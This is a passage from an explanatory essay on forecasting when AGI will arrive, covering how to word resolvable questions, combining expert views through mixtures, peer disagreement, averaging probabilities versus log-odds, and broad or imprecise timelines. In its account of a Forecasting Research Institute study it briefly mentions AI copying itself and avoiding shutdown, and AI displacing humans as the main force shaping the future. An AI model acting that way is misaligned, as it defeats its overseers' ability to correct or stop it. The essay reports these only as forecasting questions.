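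A forecast based on this clause would be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, even if the panel did its job perfectly. The panel can verify a claim only if OpenAI makes one, and OpenAI might delay or avoid doing so for commercial reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that OpenAI builds a qualifying system by some date, a 40% chance that it then says so in time, and a 70% chance that the panel agrees. The chance of a verified declaration is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 14%, far below the 50% chance that OpenAI builds the system.

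In December 2024 The Information reported that an earlier agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check that figure, so the test is fairly exact. But a popular product with modest abilities might earn that much, and a far more capable system might not if rivals sold something similar cheaply.

### Doubt about words and doubt about the world

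When a question has more than one reading, a single probability can hide what the forecaster thinks. Suppose that a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance by 2030 on a loose reading and 20% on a strict one, and that any system that meets the strict reading also meets the loose one. These numbers are invented. There are three possible outcomes:

| Situation at the end of 2030 | Probability | Loose reading | Strict reading |
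|---|---|---|---|
| A system meets both readings | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| A system meets only the loose reading | 60% | Yes | No |
| No system meets either | 20% | No | No |

If the forecaster thinks the judges are equally likely to use either reading, the probability of a "yes" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%, even though the forecaster doesn't give AGI a 50% chance under either reading. The most likely outcome, with a probability of 60%, is the middle row, in which the answer depends entirely on the reading. In that case, the forecaster should expect a dispute over wording at the end of 2030.

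A second forecaster might use one clear definition and also say 50%, because they find the evidence about AI evenly balanced. If the judges then announced that they would use the strict reading, the first forecaster would drop to 20% without having learned anything about AI, while the second would have no reason to change.

We can calculate how much the ambiguity adds to the forecast's expected error. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the forecaster knew which reading applied, the forecast would be 80% or 20%, and the expected score in either case would be 0.16. The ambiguous wording therefore accounts for 0.09 of the 0.25, or 36% of the expected error, which a clearer question would remove but AI research would not.

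If a question is already in use and nobody can change it, the forecaster can publish the 80% and the 20% separately, along with the probability of each interpretation. Readers who care about only one interpretation can then ignore the other.

### A checklist for a resolvable question

Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, reports that a colleague knew of at least five operational definitions of "human-level AGI". He sees a choice between vague questions, on which people forecast slightly different things, and precise ones, which take a lot of effort to write. For a date that people will act on, the effort is worthwhile. A writer can check a draft as follows:

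1. Start from the decision that the forecast should inform. Someone planning a career needs a different milestone from someone regulating AI research.
2. List the work, and say whether the system has to do all of it or a stated share. Include or exclude physical work explicitly. Businesses may also reorganise work around machines instead of automating it as it stands. Sempere's example is a restaurant with a menu designed for automation, so say whether that counts.
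3. Say whom the system has to match, how reliably and at what cost. A median worker and a professional at the 90th percentile are different standards.
4. Choose between being able to do the work and actually doing it, and say whether an unreleased system counts.
5. Specify the memory, tools and human help that the system may use. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness alone moved GPT-6 Astra's score by as much as 80 points.
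6. Name the judges, the evidence they will use and the deadline. Say what happens if nobody runs the test or the judges disband.
7. Try the question on today's systems and on ordinary people. If careful readers disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra already qualifies, or if most people would fail, rewrite it.
8. Check that the test can still measure systems well beyond today's best.
9. If no single question captures what matters, ask several that overlap and report each answer. Sempere describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, combines such questions into an index, though he warns that this costs more and can be dull for forecasters.

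For someone planning office training, a suitable forecast question might be "By 31 December 2032, will an AI system on general sale complete at least 90% of a fixed set of 200 week-long assignments from 50 desk jobs, without human help and for less than a worker's wages?" For each job, employers would compare the system's work with a median worker's without knowing which was which. A named testing body would run the trial every year, and the answer would be "no" if no system had passed by the deadline. The trial would be expensive, and 200 assignments can't represent all office work. But if one forecaster said 70% and another said 20%, they would almost certainly be disagreeing about AI rather than about the definition of general intelligence.

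## Setting confidence when experts disagree about formalisability

Careful wording can stop two forecasters from arguing about different milestones, but it can't settle whether intelligence has a compact theory or whether engineers need one. Byrnes believes that intelligence has a simple core and that today's language models lack it. Hänni doubts that a finite theory exists. A forecaster who has read both and can't tell who is right can work out what each view would mean for the date and combine the answers without deciding between them.

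### A forecast under each view

1. *Name the sense of formalisability in dispute.* If people disagree about whether intelligence has a formal measure, that mostly affects how they will recognise AGI. If they disagree about a compact theory, that can affect when AGI arrives.
2. *Fix one milestone and one date*, and keep them the same throughout.
3. *Suppose that each view is true in turn, and forecast the milestone.* These are conditional forecasts.
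4. *Weight the views* by how probable each one seems. The weights have to add up to 1.
5. *Multiply each chance by its weight and add up the results.* Statisticians call the combined forecast a mixture.
6. *Change the weights* and see how far the total moves.

Here is an example with three views and invented numbers:

| View | Weight | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory first: engineers need a compact theory, and one exists | 0.2 | 15% | 3% |
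| Theory optional: a compact theory exists, but engineers don't need it | 0.5 | 55% | 27.5% |
| No theory: intelligence has no compact theory | 0.3 | 40% | 12% |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **42.5%** |

The views have to exclude one another and cover every possibility. One easily missed case is that engineers need a compact theory but none exists, so nobody ever builds AGI. In this table that case belongs under "no theory", and the 40% has to allow for it.

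Suppose Byrnes then persuades the forecaster to move 0.2 of the weight from "theory optional" to "theory first". The total falls by 8 points to 34.5%, because the change equals the weight moved times the difference between the two chances, or 0.2 × (55 − 15). If the forecaster had given the same chance under all three views, the dispute would be irrelevant to this forecast, because changing the weights would not change the total. Someone who thinks that money and computing power will determine the date might well give equal chances.

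If somebody settled the dispute, the forecast would move from 42.5% to 15%, 55% or 40%, changes of 27.5, 12.5 and 2.5 points. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the average change is 12.5 points, which is large. The conditional chances matter too. Lowering the chance under "theory optional" from 55% to 35% would cut the original total by 10 points, more than moving 0.2 of the weight did. This forecaster might therefore learn more from studying how fast current methods are improving than from reading about whether intelligence has a theory.

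The weights should change as evidence arrives. Suppose 2036 ends without AGI. The forecaster had given that outcome a probability of 85% under "theory first", 45% under "theory optional" and 60% under "no theory". By Bayes' rule, the weight on "theory first" rises from 20% to 30%, the weight on "theory optional" falls from 50% to 39%, and the weight on "no theory" hardly changes. With these numbers, ten more years without AGI would be only modest evidence that engineers need a theory.

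### Shifting a forecast and widening it

Disagreement among experts can move a forecast earlier or later, and it can also spread the forecast over more years. People often move the forecast when they only have reason to spread it out.

The law of total variance separates the two. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, a common measure of spread. For a mixture of views about the date of AGI,

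total variance = average variance within the views + variance of the views' means.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two views. Under one, the mean date for AGI is 2032, with a standard deviation of 4 years. Under the other, the mean is 2052, with a standard deviation of 10 years. The combined mean is 2042. The variances within the views are 16 and 100, which average 58. Each view's mean is 10 years from the combined mean, which adds 100. The combined variance is therefore 158, and the standard deviation is 12.6 years. A forecaster who used only the average variance within the views would get a standard deviation of 7.6 years and be much too confident.

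The mean and standard deviation don't show the shape of the distribution. If the dates under each view follow a bell curve, the mixture has one peak near 2032 and a lower one near 2052, and 2042 is the least likely year between them. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 45%, because the early view makes it likely. A single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would give about 32%. So it is better to keep the views separate and combine their probabilities year by year. This also works when a view includes some probability that AGI never arrives, in which case the mean date doesn't exist.

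New evidence for the early view would shift the forecast. If it raised that view's weight to 0.8, the mean would move to 2036 and the standard deviation would fall to 9.8 years. Evidence that both views are less reliable than they seemed would widen the forecast, possibly without moving its centre. Widening the forecast around the same median makes AGI more likely by any date before the median and less likely by any date after it. For example, on a single bell curve centred on 2042, raising the standard deviation from 5 years to 12.6 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 12% to 32% and lowers the chance by 2048 from 88% to 68%.

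### Whether to split the difference

A forecaster needs a basis for weighting the views. One who has thought hard about the question will usually favour one view, but other people who have thought just as hard favour another. Philosophers call this the problem of *peer disagreement*, where a peer is someone as well placed as you are to judge a question and as likely to get it right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the study of disagreement is "a mere infant" compared with many other topics in philosophy.

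Suppose two people with equally good eyesight watch the finish of a very close horse race side by side, and each sees a different horse win. It seems unreasonable for either to stay confident. On *conciliatory* views, learning that a peer disagrees is a reason to become less confident. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the strongest common version, the equal weight view, on which a peer's conclusion should count for as much as your own. He argues that if you could favour your own judgement, you could assume in each of a series of disagreements that your peer was probably wrong, and end up believing that you were the better judge. That conclusion would be absurd, because all you would have learned about either of you is that you disagree.

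On *steadfast* views, it can be reasonable to keep your opinion when someone disagrees, because two people may have the same evidence and only one may have understood it. For example, a forecaster who has noticed that van Rooij and colleagues' proof requires a learning method to work on every distribution of data doesn't have to compromise with someone who accepts the proof. The forecaster can point to a specific mistake, which would be there even if nobody disagreed.

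Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises the problem that not everyone believes the equal weight view. If you are 90% confident in the view and a peer is 10% confident, the view itself requires you to drop to 50%. Justin, who defends the conciliatory view in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, reports that criticism of this and other kinds has been so heavy that one philosopher wrote an obituary for the view. A forecaster can avoid Weatherson's problem because averaging can be useful without being a principle of rationality. If averages of several people's forecasts have tended to be more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, that is reason enough to use them.

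Deciding who counts as a peer is harder. Elga thinks we usually can't tell in messy disputes, because people who disagree about one thing also disagree about many related things. Someone who expects a compact theory of intelligence probably also has different opinions about brains, language models and what recent test scores mean. Once you set all of that aside, you have little left to judge whether the person is as reliable as you are. This argument lets people keep their opinions in politics and ethics, but it also gives forecasters a convenient excuse to keep theirs. Track records are a better guide where they exist. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected AGI early did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it late, which is some reason to treat both groups as peers until longer records show a difference.

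Moving towards the average can also discourage researchers from pursuing ideas that most of their colleagues reject. Science may go better if some of them persist, since otherwise nobody would find out whether the ideas work. But researchers can keep working on an idea and still move their forecasts towards the average. For example, a researcher can spend ten years looking for a compact theory while giving it only a 20% chance of existing.

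Forecasters who adjust their estimates in light of other people's opinions should also publish their original estimates. Suppose one person says 10% and another 70%, and each then moves to 40%. A third person who sees only the later forecasts will think two experts independently arrived at 40%, and will be far more confident in that number than is justified.

### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

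The average of 10% and 70% is 40%. Another common way to combine them is to average the logarithms of their odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds and taking the square root. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% is odds of 1/9 and 70% is odds of 7/3. Combining these gives odds of about 0.51, or a probability of 34%.

The difference grows when one forecast is extreme. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 50% chance by some date and another, who believes it is impossible, gives it one in a million. Averaging the probabilities gives 25%, while averaging the log-odds gives 0.1%. If the second expert had said exactly zero, the log-odds method would give zero whatever the first expert thought. Supporters of log-odds see this sensitivity as an advantage, because someone who gives such a low number may know something important. But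 a person can also say "one in a million" because of a proof with a bad assumption, and that one mistake would then largely determine the combined forecast.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a different objection, that averaging log-odds may produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. To apply its example to dates, suppose AGI will arrive before 2036, between 2036 and 2060, or later than that if at all. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log-odds gives every period 32.5%, so the total is about 97%, although one of the three has to be right. Averaging probabilities gives each a third. A commenter replied that we can rescale the results until they add up, but then the probability for the first period would rise from 32.5% to 33.3% merely because somebody also asked about the other two.

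Log-odds also have a theoretical advantage. With fixed weights, averaging them gives the same result whether the forecaster updates on new evidence before or after averaging. Averaging probabilities does so only if the forecaster also updates the weights. Suppose new evidence is three times as likely if AGI comes by the date as if it doesn't. The forecasts of 10% and 70% become 25% and 87.5%, and averaging their log-odds gives 60%, as does averaging the log-odds first and updating afterwards. If the weights stay equal, averaging the updated probabilities gives 56%, while updating the original average of 40% gives 67%. But the person who said 70% gave the evidence twice the probability that the other person did, so that person's weight should rise to two thirds, which brings the average of the updated probabilities to 67% as well.

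On about 850 resolved yes-or-no Metaculus questions, averaging log-odds was slightly more accurate than averaging probabilities, with an average squared error of 0.116 compared with 0.122. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a simulation that suggests a reason. In it, several experts check on a developing situation at different times, and nobody knows who looked last. The experts who looked later tend to have more extreme forecasts, and averaging log-odds gives those forecasts more influence.

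The right rule depends on what the forecaster is combining. Only one of the three views about a theory can be true, so the forecaster should average probabilities, using the weights. If several experts have each considered everything and given an overall probability, averaging log-odds is a reasonable choice, as long as nobody's number is close to zero or one for a bad reason. If the two rules give very different answers, the forecaster should find out why the most extreme expert is so sure.

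Neither rule suits experts with independent evidence. If two experts start at 10% and each makes a separate discovery that raises their forecast to 25%, the discoveries together justify 50%, which is higher than either forecast. But AI forecasters rarely have independent evidence. Most study the same papers and graphs, so two similar forecasts shouldn't make anyone much more confident than one would.

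### How much the cruxes explained

If experts disagree because they expect different things to happen soon, they could agree in advance on what would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project on AI risk that tried to find questions whose answers would do this, known as *cruxes*. The project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The sceptics worked on it for a median of 80 hours and the worried group for 31. They read background material, debated online, and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's position.

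The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median sceptic gave this a 0.10% chance and the median worried participant 25%. After eight weeks, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The debate only partly explains even this small change, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI.

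Participants and organisers suggested about 250 cruxes, which would mostly resolve by 2030. To judge a crux, the organisers asked each person for the probability of a catastrophe if the answer was yes, then worked out how far the two sides could be expected to move. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the other side would become less worried if it was no. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

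Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason for the gap. They agreed that AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to broader habits of thought. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

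The group was small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed. The 5% also depends on the participants' own predictions of how they would change their minds, and the subject was catastrophe rather than the date of AGI. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that experts would agree about timelines if someone settled whether intelligence has a theory.

Two forecasters can check how much of their disagreement comes from their views on formalisability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an optimist uses the weights and chances in the table above and gets 42.5%. A pessimist gives 0.6 to "theory first", 0.1 to "theory optional" and 0.3 to "no theory", with chances of 10%, 30% and 20%, and gets 15%, which is 27.5 points lower. If the pessimist adopted the optimist's weights, the pessimist's forecast would rise to 23% and the gap would shrink by 8 points, or 29%. If the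 optimist adopted the pessimist's weights instead, the optimist's forecast would fall to 26.5% and the gap would shrink by 16 points, or 58%. Either way, a large part of the disagreement would remain even if they agreed completely about formalisability, so they would do better to spend some of their time on why they expect such different dates under the same view.

### Broad timelines and the case for planning around short ones

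Forecasters can respond to lasting disagreement by adopting *broad timelines*, a distribution that gives substantial probability to both early and late dates. The main argument is that well-informed people from several fields disagree, and nobody can show that one group reasons much better than the others. A forecaster with a narrow range would have to be nearly sure that most of these people are wrong.

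The experts' own distributions are also wider than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI early. In 2026, his most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. He put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on later ones. Anyone who heard only "2030" would probably imagine a range of a few years on either side, and might call him wrong if such AI had not arrived by 2031.

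When credible dates for AGI run from next year to 2060, an official can't prepare only for 2060. Waiting until the experts agree is no better, because they may not agree until AGI is almost here. Many slow projects are still worthwhile under a broad forecast. If there is a 20% chance that AI transforms the world within five years, a project that takes five years to produce results keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, and slow projects such as founding a research field can be worth several times as much as quicker ones.

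The reply is that short timelines deserve more planning than their probability alone would justify. If AGI arrives soon, fewer people will have prepared for it, so each person's work will count for more. The world will also be much as it is now, so it is easier to design plans that suit it. Preparations for an early arrival often remain useful if AGI comes late, whereas a twenty-year plan does little good if AGI comes in three years.

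This argument is about effort, and it can be right without changing any probability. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AGI arrives within five years, and an hour of preparation is worth three times as much if it does. The early case then scores 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and the late case 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, so they deserve equal attention even though the forecast is still 25%. A forecaster who reports 50% because the early case deserves half the attention has confused the share of attention with the probability, and readers who then apply the factor of three themselves will count it twice.

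It is hard to judge how large the factor should be. It falls as more people prepare for an early arrival, since the most useful work gets done first, and some people in AI safety think their field already focuses enough on that case. Governments have probably done too little to prepare for either an early or a late arrival. The right factor can therefore differ between a safety researcher and a minister with the same forecast.

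### Imprecise probabilities

Even a broad timeline gives each year an exact probability, and some critics think that claims too much. Forecasters learn to trust their intuitions by making predictions and seeing the results, but they can't practise on repeated arrivals of AGI. The critics say that if you can find no reason to prefer a median of 2040 to one of 2050, you should report the whole range rather than pick either year or the midpoint. This is called an *imprecise probability*. It differs from a wide distribution, which can stretch from 2027 to 2150 and still have a median of exactly 2043.

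CSET, the think tank that combines forecasting questions into indexes, makes a similar argument about AI risk, where it thinks ignorance matters more than randomness. It illustrates the difference with a die that has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides you haven't seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET would report both figures, the lower as "Belief" and the upper as "Plausibility", because a single number would hide how little you know about the die.

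The forecaster can do the same with the three views. Suppose they can't decide whether to give "theory first" a weight of 0.2 or 0.4, with any extra weight taken from "theory optional", and can only narrow the chance under "theory optional" to between 45% and 65%. The total then ranges from 31.5% to 47.5%, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting 42.5% alone.

But the ends of the range are as hard to justify as the single number was. Why should the weight stop at 0.4 and not 0.45? A range can also be too wide to settle a decision. If a charity will start a programme only if the chance of AGI by 2036 is above 40%, it can't decide from a range of 31.5% to 47.5%, though it can see that the decision is close. And the usual scoring rules need one number, so the accuracy of a forecaster who publishes only ranges is hard to check.

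Forecasters can give the critics some of what they want without giving up exact probabilities. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands the same way 80% of the time, but you don't know which way. Your forecast of heads on the first toss is 50% for both. After a few dozen tosses, it will still be 50% for the fair coin but almost certainly close to 80% or 20% for the other. Similarly, a forecaster can publish 42.5% and add that it would move by 12.5 points on average if somebody settled the dispute about theory. Readers then have a number they can use and score, and they know how fragile it is. The range is a useful addition when the forecaster can't even choose the weights, as long as it doesn't replace the number.

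### Two common errors

The first error is to treat the lack of a definition of intelligence only as a reason to expect AGI later. If we don't know what general intelligence requires, it could require less than we thought as well as more, so the doubt is a reason to widen the forecast in both directions. For someone with a median of 2041, widening the forecast around that date makes AGI before 2036 more likely. Moving the median to 2060 needs a further reason, such as evidence that engineers have to find a theory of intelligence first.

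This error is easy to miss because widening a forecast stretches it further on the late side, since AGI can't arrive before today. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 thinks AGI is about 15 years away, give or take a factor of two. The range is then 7.5 to 30 years, or 2034 to 2056. With a factor of four, it is about 4 to 60 years, or 2030 to 2086. The late end has moved by 30 years and the early end by only four, but the median is still 2041. A forecaster who reports the mean date instead will see it move later and may conclude that the evidence favours a later arrival, when only the spread has changed.

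The other error is to count one doubt more than once. The forecaster who started at 42.5% might worry that AGI needs a theory nobody has. Moving 0.2 of the weight from "theory optional" to "theory first" accounts for that worry and lowers the total to 34.5%. But the forecaster then also cuts the chance under "theory optional" from 55% to 45%, which lowers the total to 31.5%. This cut makes no sense, because engineers don't need the theory under that view. Finally, the forecaster takes off another fifth in case AGI is impossible without a theory, although the 40% under "no theory" already allowed for that. The total is now about 25%, more than 17 points below where it started, and only the first 8 points of that drop were justified.

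Averaging with other people's forecasts can also count the same doubt twice. Suppose a sceptic says 10% because nobody has a theory of intelligence. A forecaster who has already lowered their overall probability for that reason counts the doubt again if they average it with the sceptic's 10%. One precaution is to write each doubt next to the one number it changes, whether that is a weight, a conditional probability or the probability that judges will read the question strictly. The forecaster can then check which of those doubts the other person's number already includes before averaging.
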